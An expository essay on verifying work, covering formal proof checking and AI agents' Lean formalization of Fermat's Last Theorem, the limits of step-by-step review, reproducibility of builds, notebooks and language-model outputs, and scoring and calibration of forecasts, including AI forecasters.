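The research plan is last because checking it properly takes more work than writing it. A scientist might plan a trial of Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet in a week, and a reviewer might need only an afternoon to notice that it has too few participants. But someone has to carry out the plan for years to find out whether it works, and would have to carry out the alternatives as well to find out whether it was the best one. Motwani and colleagues propose extending their method to research by judging the output of each stage before the model starts the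 next, but they have not yet tried it.

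## Can other work be checked one small step at a time?

Motwani and colleagues propose judging a research project stage by stage, which makes sense only if a project is sound whenever all its stages are. Formal proofs work this way. A checker can judge each step without judging the rest, a property called local checkability, and if every step passes, the proof is valid. Where other work has this property, strangers can divide the checking, and nobody has to keep the whole work in mind.

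### How errors add up

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the whole argument is right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Steps | Each right 99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An author who makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can therefore write an argument ten times as long with about the same chance of getting every step right. Published mathematics is probably more reliable than this suggests, because mathematicians can often repair a wrong step and still prove the theorem.

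A checker improves the odds because the author can correct the steps it rejects. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong steps and the author corrects them properly. The chance of an error in each step falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the 1,000-step argument is right with probability 0.90. A kernel without bugs catches every invalid step, so this probability no longer falls as the proof gets longer. Readers may still doubt the kernel or the formal statement, but those doubts don't grow with the number of steps.

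### Blueprints and dependency graphs

People who formalize a long proof usually start with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that splits the proof into definitions and lemmas, which are smaller theorems used on the way to the main one. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe a tool by Patrick Massot and others that links each item in the plan to its Lean version. It also draws a dependency graph, which shows which lemmas each proof uses and which are finished. A typical project then goes like this:

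1. The organisers write the formal statements of the lemmas and leave the proofs blank.
2. A contributor claims a lemma and proves it, taking for granted the statements it depends on.
3. Lean checks the proof. The organisers don't have to know or trust the contributor to rely on the result.
4. Once every lemma has a proof, so does the main theorem.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents an online platform for such projects and illustrates it with Hao Huang's theorem about cubes of any dimension. In four dimensions, the cube's points are the 16 strings of four bits, and two points are neighbours if their strings differ in exactly one bit. By Huang's theorem, any nine of these points include at least one with two or more neighbours among the other eight.

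The proof uses a table of numbers, A, with one row and one column for each point. The table is symmetric, meaning each row is the same as the corresponding column. Every symmetric table has a list of numbers called eigenvalues, but we can follow the argument without knowing what they are. The argument depends on four statements.

| Lemma | Statement |
|---|---|
| Entries | A contains only 0, 1 and −1, and an entry is non-zero exactly when its row and column belong to neighbours. |
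| Eigenvalues | From largest to smallest, the eigenvalues of A are 2 eight times and then −2 eight times. |
| Interlacing | If we delete seven rows and the matching columns from a symmetric 16-by-16 table, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the eighth largest of the original. |
| Degree | If a symmetric table contains only 0, 1 and −1, and is non-zero only between neighbours, some point has at least as many neighbours as the table's largest eigenvalue. |

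We choose any nine points and delete the rows and columns of the other seven from A. The eighth-largest eigenvalue of A is 2, so by Interlacing the remaining table has an eigenvalue of at least 2. By Entries and Degree, one of the nine points has at least two neighbours among the other eight.

The argument above proves the theorem from the four lemmas without explaining why any of them is true. Someone can prove Degree without having heard of Huang's theorem, and a different proof of Degree wouldn't change the argument. But a different statement of Degree might require a different argument, so Chen and colleagues don't let anyone edit a statement once it is on the platform.

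Contributors can also find out that a lemma is false before anyone has wasted much time on it. In the project to formalize Huang's theorem, one AI agent built an argument on a lemma that left out a boundary case, and a second agent then disproved the lemma. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

However, checking each proof against the statements it uses misses one kind of error, circular reasoning. If the proof of Interlacing relied on Degree and the proof of Degree relied on Interlacing, both proofs would pass, but neither lemma would be established. Someone also has to confirm that the graph contains no cycles. A program can do this quickly, but it has to check the whole graph.

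### Proofs by many contributors

In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to see how far this kind of collaboration could go. The project concerned operations that combine two things into one, as addition does, and simple laws that an operation may obey, such as that order doesn't matter or that grouping doesn't matter. The first of these laws doesn't imply the second, as averaging shows. The order of two numbers doesn't affect their average, but averaging 0 with 4 and then the result with 8 gives 5, while averaging 4 with 8 and then 0 with the result gives 3.

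The project set out to determine whether each of the 4,694 simplest laws implies each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. More than fifty contributors from different backgrounds and time zones had answered all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications hold. Many of the rest were easy to refute, because a single operation can be a counterexample to thousands of implications. The hardest to refute took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

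Lean checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, less than 3% of the 22 million answers, and other programs worked out the rest using simple rules. One rule is that if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Bolan and colleagues say that Lean could in principle check this stage too. The rules are simple enough that an error seems unlikely, but for most of the answers a reader has to trust some software outside Lean's kernel.

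The project also had to use its blueprint differently. A blueprint normally starts from a known proof, but nobody knew these proofs in advance. Contributors found ideas that settled many pairs at once, and the blueprint became a record of their methods. So people doing new research may not be able to split up the work until they have done much of it.

How finely people have to split a proof depends on who will fill the gaps. In 2025 an AI agent called Gauss formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number. On the Lean users' forum, Jason Rute noted that many lemmas in its blueprint were very basic, and asked whether people had broken lemmas up whenever Gauss got stuck. Auguste Poiroux replied that Gauss had improved during the work, so the gaps between lemmas were larger nearer the final theorem.

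### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize a modern version of the proof. Contributors can work on the area of mathematics they like best, and as Plus Magazine puts it, "Nobody has to know how the entire proof works."

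In August 2026 a team of Claude agents finished a different version first. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. They proved some 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. If people had proved that many theorems without a checker, with a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of no mistakes would have been about 5%.

Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, where a shared dependency graph recorded which theorems were still open. Anthropic also credits the platform's faster compilation and the descriptions that let agents search for earlier results. Without a controlled comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the graph.

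The platform checked each proof only against the statements that proof used. It marked the main theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built everything as a single Lean project a day later. The single build rules out circular proofs, because a Lean file can use only theorems from files that Lean has already processed. The result also passed Comparator and nanoda, the independent checking tools that volunteers later ran on the Riemann proof.

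In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard describes compiling the proof and running comparator on it himself. He also points out that its main argument works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17. This is enough because other people had already formalized the theorem for a class of exponents that includes every odd prime below 37. Any n greater than 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and Fermat himself found an argument for 4. Different people wrote the two formalizations using different methods, but a reader can see from their statements alone that together they cover every odd prime.

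### What the checker does not vet

The kernel does not check whether the plan is good. On the fourth day of the Fermat project, one agent estimated that a lemma would take days. Another noticed that the lemma's proof needed one of the deepest theorems in the project, which the agents expected to take months. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to finish a part estimated to take "weeks". The number of proved lemmas is therefore a poor guide to how much work is left.

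A false lemma wastes time, but it can't make the main theorem false, because a sound kernel won't accept any proof of the lemma. To avoid wasting time, the agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, but this review was fallible. On the last day, an agent found a counterexample to a lemma that another agent had approved, by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

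Mistakes in the main statement and its definitions can pass every check, so Chen and colleagues ask people to review these and the most important lemmas before a project opens. The agents can then add thousands of smaller lemmas without further human review.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the lemmas are useful. In its own assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude notes that its proof includes famous theorems only in the cases the argument needed, so nobody should cite them as the general theorems. Claude also describes the drawbacks of having agents work on each theorem in isolation. About a fifth of all lines in the proof files are copies of lines elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 files needed individual repair.

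### Contracts between functions

Programmers can divide their work in almost the same way. A function is a piece of a program that other pieces can use, and its contract states what the function requires and guarantees. For example, a square-root function might require that its input is not negative and guarantee that its result, multiplied by itself, is within 0.001 of the input. Someone who writes a function to calculate distances can rely on that guarantee without reading the square-root code. They only have to show that the number they pass to the square-root function, such as a² + b², is never negative.

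The contract serves the same purpose as the statement of a lemma. If each function meets its contract whenever the functions it uses meet theirs, the whole program meets its contract. Maurer's 1979 plan for dividing up a verification worked this way. The types that a compiler checks are simpler contracts, such as "takes a number and returns a number".

Circular reasoning is a danger here too. Suppose two functions each get their answer by calling the other. Neither ever returns, so both would satisfy contracts that only restrict what a function returns. Verifiers therefore need a separate proof that the program stops.

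Contracts can also leave out things that matter only when functions are combined. If ten functions each hold 200 megabytes of memory at the same time, a computer with one gigabyte will run out, even though each function follows its contract. Programmers can add memory limits to the contracts once they think of them. Fonseca and colleagues found another weak point in distributed systems, which is code that has no contracts. But code with full contracts and proofs can be checked one small step at a time almost exactly as formal mathematics can.

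### When every step looks sound

A valid deduction stays valid whatever else we learn. If q follows from p, it still follows from p and r together, so a checker can ignore r. Reasoning from evidence doesn't have this property. If we know only that an animal is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that it flies, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if we learn it is a penguin. To check a step like this, we need to know whether any other information undermines it.

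Suppose a report argues that making buses free cleaned a city's air. It says that bus journeys rose by 30% after the change, that more bus journeys usually mean fewer car journeys, and that fewer car journeys mean less pollution. Three reviewers who each see only one step might all approve. But if most of the new passengers used to walk, car journeys will hardly have changed, and the report's author could leave this out without writing anything false.

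A word can also change its meaning between steps. One section of a report says a drug is effective, meaning a trial found a measurable benefit. A later section says doctors should prescribe effective drugs, meaning drugs whose benefits outweigh their side effects. Each section is reasonable on its own. In Lean, the two meanings would need separate definitions, and the second step would fail until somebody proved that the first implied the second.

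Errors in different steps may also have a common cause, like the bug that lean4lean shared with Lean's official kernel. If three surveys support a conclusion but all used the same faulty list of addresses, all three could easily be wrong. A reviewer who sees only one survey can't know that the others used the same list.

### An experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people can judge an informal argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At least four judges, who had not read the review, rated each step. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

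There were 49 claims, 24 of them true, and their arguments averaged about four steps. Without evidence, the judges did no better than guessing. The best results came from a strict rule that passed a step only if even the most sceptical judges gave it a probability of about 23% or more. With this rule, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%.

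This is better than guessing, but Ought chose the rule after seeing the results, and accuracy was 59% under another reasonable rule. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Accuracy on single-step arguments was 65% under the rule that worked best for them, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument further helped.

Under the 59% rule, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations from a review called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem likely. But other parts of the review suggested they were immature adults, and one was a college graduate. The second expert could reply only with short quotations, and no short quotation brought these clues together.

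Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the film's artistic treatment of history was what excited the reviewer. Judges missed the switch from art to politics, although the step they were checking contained everything they needed to notice it.

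Ought suggested letting the second expert explain objections in their own words, which would have helped with the high-school claim. In debate between AI systems, the opponent can already do this, and the judge usually sees the whole exchange. Ought also suggested splitting arguments into more, simpler steps. This might prevent some mistakes, but it gives judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If they have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, a sound 20-step argument will pass only 12% of the time.

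## Can the check be repeated with the same result?

A kernel that accepts a proof today will accept it again tomorrow. It is deterministic, which means the same input always leads to the same output. This is because it only compares symbols and calculates with whole numbers, which it stores exactly, and its entire input is one fixed file. It doesn't read the clock, use the network or pick random numbers, so the time and place of the check can't affect the verdict. Interactive proofs are not deterministic because they rely on coin flips. Ought's judges often disagreed about the same step, so a new panel might have reached a different verdict on the same argument.

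The computer affects how long a check takes and whether it finishes. According to Head Topics, nanoda accepted the Riemann proof in about 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in about 3 minutes 15 seconds. A checker that runs out of memory or reaches a step limit, as lean4lean did on five modules, has not shown that the proof is invalid.

### Scripts and exported proofs

The script that a person or an AI system writes is more fragile than the proof object, because the proof assistant has to expand the script into that object. Suppose a script proves that x + 0 = x by citing a library theorem called `add_zero`. If the library's maintainers rename the theorem, the script stops working, although the mathematics hasn't changed. Other scripts tell the proof assistant to search the library for useful theorems, and new theorems can change how that search proceeds. A changed definition may be worse,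 because the script might still work but prove something slightly different.

An exported proof avoids these problems because the file contains the statement, its proof object and every definition and theorem they depend on, down to the axioms. In the example, the file would include the proof of `add_zero` under the old name, so it wouldn't matter if the library later renamed the theorem.

Even so, people mostly exchange scripts. Mathematics and Computation observes that Coq users download and compile one another's scripts, and that hardly anyone shares the compiled files. A guide called *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) shows how convenient this is while the software is current. To check a Lean proof about an error-correcting code, a reader runs one command to download library files, which takes about a minute, and another to build the proof, which takes a few minutes. The download may no longer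 be available in thirty years.

Rerunning a script can also waste time repeating searches whose results are already known. In the comments on Mathematics and Computation, Günter Rote mentions reports that the exported Kepler proof runs much faster than the original scripts. Matt Oliveri replies that the scripts are slow because they repeat the search. He suggests that proof assistants record what a search found in a second script, which could then skip the search.

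The Lean community asks authors to record the exact versions of the software their projects use, which programmers call "pinning". For example, *LeanSha256* (2026), a package's entry in the Lean software index Reservoir, records that one particular state of the package's files builds with Lean 4.29.1. Someone who replays a script in 2056 will also need copies of that software and a computer that can still run it, or a simulation of one.

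To recheck an exported proof, a reader needs only the file, a description of its format and Lean's rules, because these are enough to write a new checker. Publishing a fingerprint of the file also helps. The package in the Reservoir example calculates one kind, SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint is very good evidence that the file is the original.

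### Reproducible builds

The volunteers who compiled the Riemann proof compared their exported files byte by byte. Software developers do the same with compiled programs, and call the practice reproducible builds. Most people receive a program as machine code and can't tell whether it came from the published source code. With a reproducible build, several people independently compile the source and compare their results, bit by bit, with the distributed program. If all the copies match, the program came from that source, unless the same fault or attacker has corrupted everyone's compiler.

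Builds often fail to match at first because the tools copy irrelevant facts into the program, such as the time, the name of the folder and the order in which the disk listed the files. Developers can set the tools to use the date of the last change to the source, replace the folder name with a neutral one and sort the files. They also have to use the same version of the compiler, since a newer one may produce different machine instructions from the same source.

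In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders put malicious code into network-management software made by SolarWinds, an American company. They altered the source only while the company's server was compiling it, so anyone who inspected the stored source would have found nothing wrong. If SolarWinds had made its builds reproducible and repeated them on a clean machine, the compiled programs would have differed, exposing the change.

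Reproducible builds are the closest thing in software to replaying a proof, but matching builds confirm only which source code a program was built from, while a kernel's replay confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms. Everyone who compiled the faulty version of lean-zip could have got identical files, and every copy would still have crashed on the same 156-byte input.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

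Scientific programs usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4.

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1004 again, which rounds to 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the sum in brackets is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

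The exact answer is 1008. The computer followed its rules correctly both times, but the answer depends on the order of the additions.

Real computers often keep about 16 digits, so the differences are usually tiny. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true total is zero, but he got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

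Fast computers divide a long sum among many processors. If a program adds the partial sums as they arrive, the order can change from one run to the next, and so can the result. Scientists therefore often count two results as the same if they agree to, say, six digits. This is sensible, but two readers could choose different numbers of digits. A kernel returns only "accept" or "reject", so comparing its results requires no such choice.

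### Language models at temperature zero

A small rounding difference can visibly change a program's output when the program uses the rounded number to make a choice. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

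Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

A language model can answer the same request differently because the number of other people using the server affects the rounding in its calculations. The server handles requests from many users together, and the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Many people had blamed processors that finish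 in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this wasn't the cause, because the calculations that produce an answer avoid such races, and an identical batch of requests gives identical results.

The company replaced the operations responsible with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. To measure the effect on speed, it timed 1,000 requests to a smaller model on one graphics processor.

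| Software | Time |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds |
| Fixed order, first version | 55 seconds |
| Fixed order, after one improvement | 42 seconds |

The improved version still took about 60% longer, though Thinking Machines had not put much effort into making it fast. Getting the same answer later also requires keeping the same hardware and software versions, because a different processor or library version may add numbers in a different order.

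This matters if people use language models as judges, as Naik and colleagues did with mathematical proofs. A fixed order of addition would let a reader confirm that a model gave the reported verdict. It would not make the verdict more accurate, and it could hide uncertainty that would otherwise probably show up as different verdicts on the same question. Asking the question in several wordings could still reveal that uncertainty.

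### Rerunning scientists' notebooks

Rounding is a minor obstacle for most published research, because the code usually fails before it produces any numbers. Many scientists publish their calculations as Jupyter notebooks, which are files that combine code, explanations and results. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, found 27,271 notebooks linked to papers in PubMed Central, an online library of biomedical research. They used a program to try to rerun 15,817 of them, all written in Python.

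| Stage reached | Notebooks | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 15,817 | 100% |
| Required software installed | 10,388 | 65.7% |
| Ran without errors | 1,203 | 7.6% |
| Gave the original results | 879 | 5.6% |

Most of the notebooks that failed after installation needed missing software. Others needed a data file that had not been included or whose specified location existed only on the author's computer. These numbers measure how rarely a stranger can get the published answer just by running the notebook, which is roughly the kind of repeatability a proof assistant's kernel offers. They don't show that 94% of the results were wrong because, as Samuel and Mietchen point out, a person could often fix such problems by hand.

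Of the 1,203 notebooks that ran, 324 gave results that differed from the originals. At most one of those 324 came with a standard list of the software it needed, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave the original results. Without a list, the rerun used default software versions, which may have differed from those used originally. Chance and changing data could also explain some of the differences, but Samuel and Mietchen would not expect either to be so closely linked to whether a notebook had a list.

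Their own study was hard to repeat too. They ran it in 2021 and again in 2023, when they had to update their code because other people's software had changed. A power failure and storage faults also interrupted the second run, which took 43 days.

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, tried to improve on this with 443 notebooks from the same collection. Their program identified missing software from the code, then ran each project in a container, an isolated environment with its own software. Only 59 notebooks ran without errors, and 15 matched the original in every cell, or block of code. The sample wasn't random, so these rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Samuel and colleagues also report a 71.5% success rate for projects without a software list, which is hard to reconcile with 59 out of 443, so the counts are probably the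 safer guide.

They found that 114 of the notebooks used random numbers, the clock or something else that can vary between runs. Programs usually calculate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so an author can make them repeat exactly by fixing the seed. A search for code that uses random numbers doesn't show whether the author did this. A notebook that prints the current time will never match completely, even if all its scientific results are the same.

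### New data and old errors

Even if every notebook ran perfectly, readers would learn only that the code and data produce the published numbers. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes this check from two others. Researchers can analyse the same data in a different way to see whether the finding is robust, or collect new data to see whether it replicates. Large studies published in April 2026 applied all three tests to research in the social and behavioural sciences.

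| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 54% of 143 papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately |
| Same data, different analysis | 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction |
| New data | 49% replicated, in a study of 164 papers |

The figures for repeating the same analysis come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, and the 49% comes from Karolinska Institutet (2026). The 72% comes from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), which covered only those two fields. Because the tests used different sets of papers, the three rows don't show how many findings would pass every test.

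When the researchers had both the original data and the original code, they reproduced 77% of papers precisely. About 9% still gave completely different results, according to The New York Times (2026). The cause may have been an error such as a mistake in preparing the data or a published number that came from an earlier version of the code.

Two experiments can disagree even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a drug works, and a well-run trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If two teams each run such a trial, there is a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) that only one detects it. The results can differ because the trials involve different patients, and people vary. Rerunning the first team's calculation would give the same answer every time but no new evidence about the drug. A theorem doesn't depend on a sample, so replaying its proof tests everything the proof is supposed to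 establish.

Replaying an analysis also repeats any errors in it. Suppose eight patients' blood pressure fell by 8 points each, and two other patients missed their second appointment. If the code records a missing measurement as no change, the average fall is 6.4 points instead of 8. Every replay in a pinned container will give the same 6.4, whichever computer runs it.

But people can find such an error much more easily when they can run the code. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper that came with a Jupyter notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to repeat the calculations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

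## Can a track record replace the checking of single forecasts?

Researchers can rerun a calculation, but they can check a forecast for tomorrow against only one outcome. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain in London tomorrow. If it stays dry, she can fairly reply that she gave dry weather a 30% chance. If it rains, a rival who said 40% can make the same sort of reply.

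People therefore check a forecaster's record instead of each forecast. If she has given a 70% chance of rain a hundred times and it rained on about 70 of those occasions, her next 70% forecast deserves some trust. How much depends on how long the record is and whether she could have built it without knowing anything about the weather.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Once everyone agrees on what counts as rain, we can score each forecast. Let p be the probability the forecaster states, and let o be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Two scores are commonly used, and lower is better for both.

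- The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (p − o)².
- The logarithmic score is −ln p if it rains and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

A 70% forecast of rain gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 1.20.

Suppose she believes the probability of rain is q but might state some other number, p. Her expected Brier score is:

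q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so her best policy is to state the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and the logarithmic score is also proper.

Some sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If we used the plain distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), someone who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p is 1, so she would do best by claiming certainty.

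The two proper scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which later forecasts can't offset, however good they are.

### Calibration and resolution

An average Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

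Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

For each probability she stated, we find how often it rained on the days she stated it. The calibration error is the squared difference between that probability and that frequency, averaged over all her forecasts. Resolution is the squared difference between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain, averaged in the same way, so it is high if her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of rain, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

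Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Half the mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 40 of those 50 days but on only 10 of the 50 that start clear.

| Forecast on cloudy and clear mornings | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Someone who always says there is a 50% chance of rain can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a case where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones has no calibration error, and neither does one who always says 50%, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

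The overconfident forecaster in the last row is badly calibrated but more useful than the one in the first row, because a reader can correct her by treating each 100% as 80%. Foster and Hart proved that a reader can make such corrections as the forecasts come in and, over a long record, remove nearly all of the calibration error from the score. Such corrections cannot add resolution to a forecast of 50% every day.

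### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose events happen 70% of the time when a forecaster says 80%. Ten forecasts are too few to expose her, because even someone whose 80% is accurate will see seven or fewer of the ten events happen about a third of the time. By the usual standards, we want at most a 5% chance of accusing an accurate forecaster and at least an 80% chance of catching an inaccurate one. The number of forecasts needed is then about:

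[(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 137

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The 0.1 is the gap between 80% and 70%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed, so telling 75% from 80% takes about 530.

Those 137 forecasts test only how often events happen when she gives them an 80% chance. Psychologists usually sort forecasts into ten ranges and compare how often the events in each range happened with the middle of that range, as *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes. Testing all ten ranges this closely would take well over a thousand forecasts.

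The questions also have to be independent. If 137 questions all depend on who wins one election, they provide little more evidence than a single question. Some subjects never produce enough questions. The US Federal Reserve normally decides on interest rates eight times a year, so 137 forecasts of its decisions would take about 17 years, by which time the forecaster may have changed her methods or retired.

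### Passing the test without knowing anything

Even a long record of good calibration may not show that a forecaster knows anything. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra considered a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and plays a game against an opponent, Nature, which may choose the weather to make her look bad.

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, some sequence of weather will make her stated probabilities differ widely from the observed frequencies. The statistician Philip Dawid gave an example in which it rains exactly when the rule gives a chance of rain below 50%, so all her low forecasts precede wet days and all her high ones precede dry days. But Foster and Vohra proved that if she may randomize her forecasts, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

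One method uses the ten ranges. A range is "too wet" if rain followed her past forecasts in that range more often than its upper end, and "too dry" if rain followed them less often than its lower end.

1. If some range is neither too wet nor too dry, she makes a forecast in that range.
2. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring ranges of which the lower is too wet and the upper too dry. Such a pair must exist, because the lowest range can't be too dry and the highest can't be too wet.
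3. She picks one of the pair at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of the two errors.

Suppose it has rained more often than a forecaster predicted when her forecasts were between 40% and 50%, and less often when they were between 50% and 60%. If it rains today, a forecast in the upper range improves her record and one in the lower range makes it worse. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. If she chooses between the ranges at random with the right odds, the expected gain and loss cancel in either case, provided the weather doesn't depend on today's random choice. Her total error then grows much more slowly than the number of forecasts, so she can bring her average error towards zero using only her past forecasts and whether it rained.

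In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a similar result for every test, however clever, that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. His argument also treats the test as a game. A forecaster who knew the probabilities Nature used could pass by announcing them, whatever they were. A standard theorem about games then implies that a single random strategy almost always passes, whatever the probabilities are, even if the forecaster doesn't know them. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests that may run for ever, as long as the decision to reject a forecaster on a given day doesn't depend on what she would have predicted for later days.

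### Tests that ignorance can't pass

The simplest solution is to compare forecasters on the same questions. The method above guarantees calibration but not resolution. With the cloudy and clear mornings, it would end up forecasting about 50% and score about 0.25, while someone who looked at the clouds could score 0.16. The comparison shows only which forecaster is better. A score of 0.16 might be excellent in London but terrible in a desert, where someone who gave a 2% chance of rain every day would do better.

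Another way around Sandroni's theorem relies on limited computing power. The theorem shows that a strategy exists, but not that anyone could carry it out. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra described a test that an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only by solving problems thought to be too hard for any computer. For example, the data might first give the product of two enormous primes and then the primes themselves, and the test could require forecasters to assign a high probability to the primes' digits. Someone who knew how the data arose could do this, but an ignorant forecaster would have to factor the product.

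Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask for predictions that no efficient test could refute, instead of trying to recover the true probabilities. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out a basic version of the definition. We draw a person at random from a population and give a program, called a distinguisher, the person's details and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of a coin flip weighted by the model's prediction. The model passes if every distinguisher in a chosen collection is almost equally likely to output "real" in the two cases.

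Suppose a model gives every patient a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month, and 30% do return. But if 20% of diabetic patients return and 40% of the others do, a distinguisher that checks for diabetes does better than guessing, and the model fails. The model has to be right about every group that a distinguisher in the collection can pick out, not just on average. Dwork and colleagues also define stricter versions, in which the distinguisher may see the prediction or even inspect the model, and show that the strictest are harder to achieve. But no version can show that a particular patient's 30% is correct, because two patients whom no distinguisher in the collection can tell apart may face different risks.

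### AI forecasters in late 2026

The evidence about AI systems is mostly comparative. Much of it comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems submit their forecasts. Some questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In these markets, a price of 36 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens amounts to a forecast of 36%.

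In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction markets.

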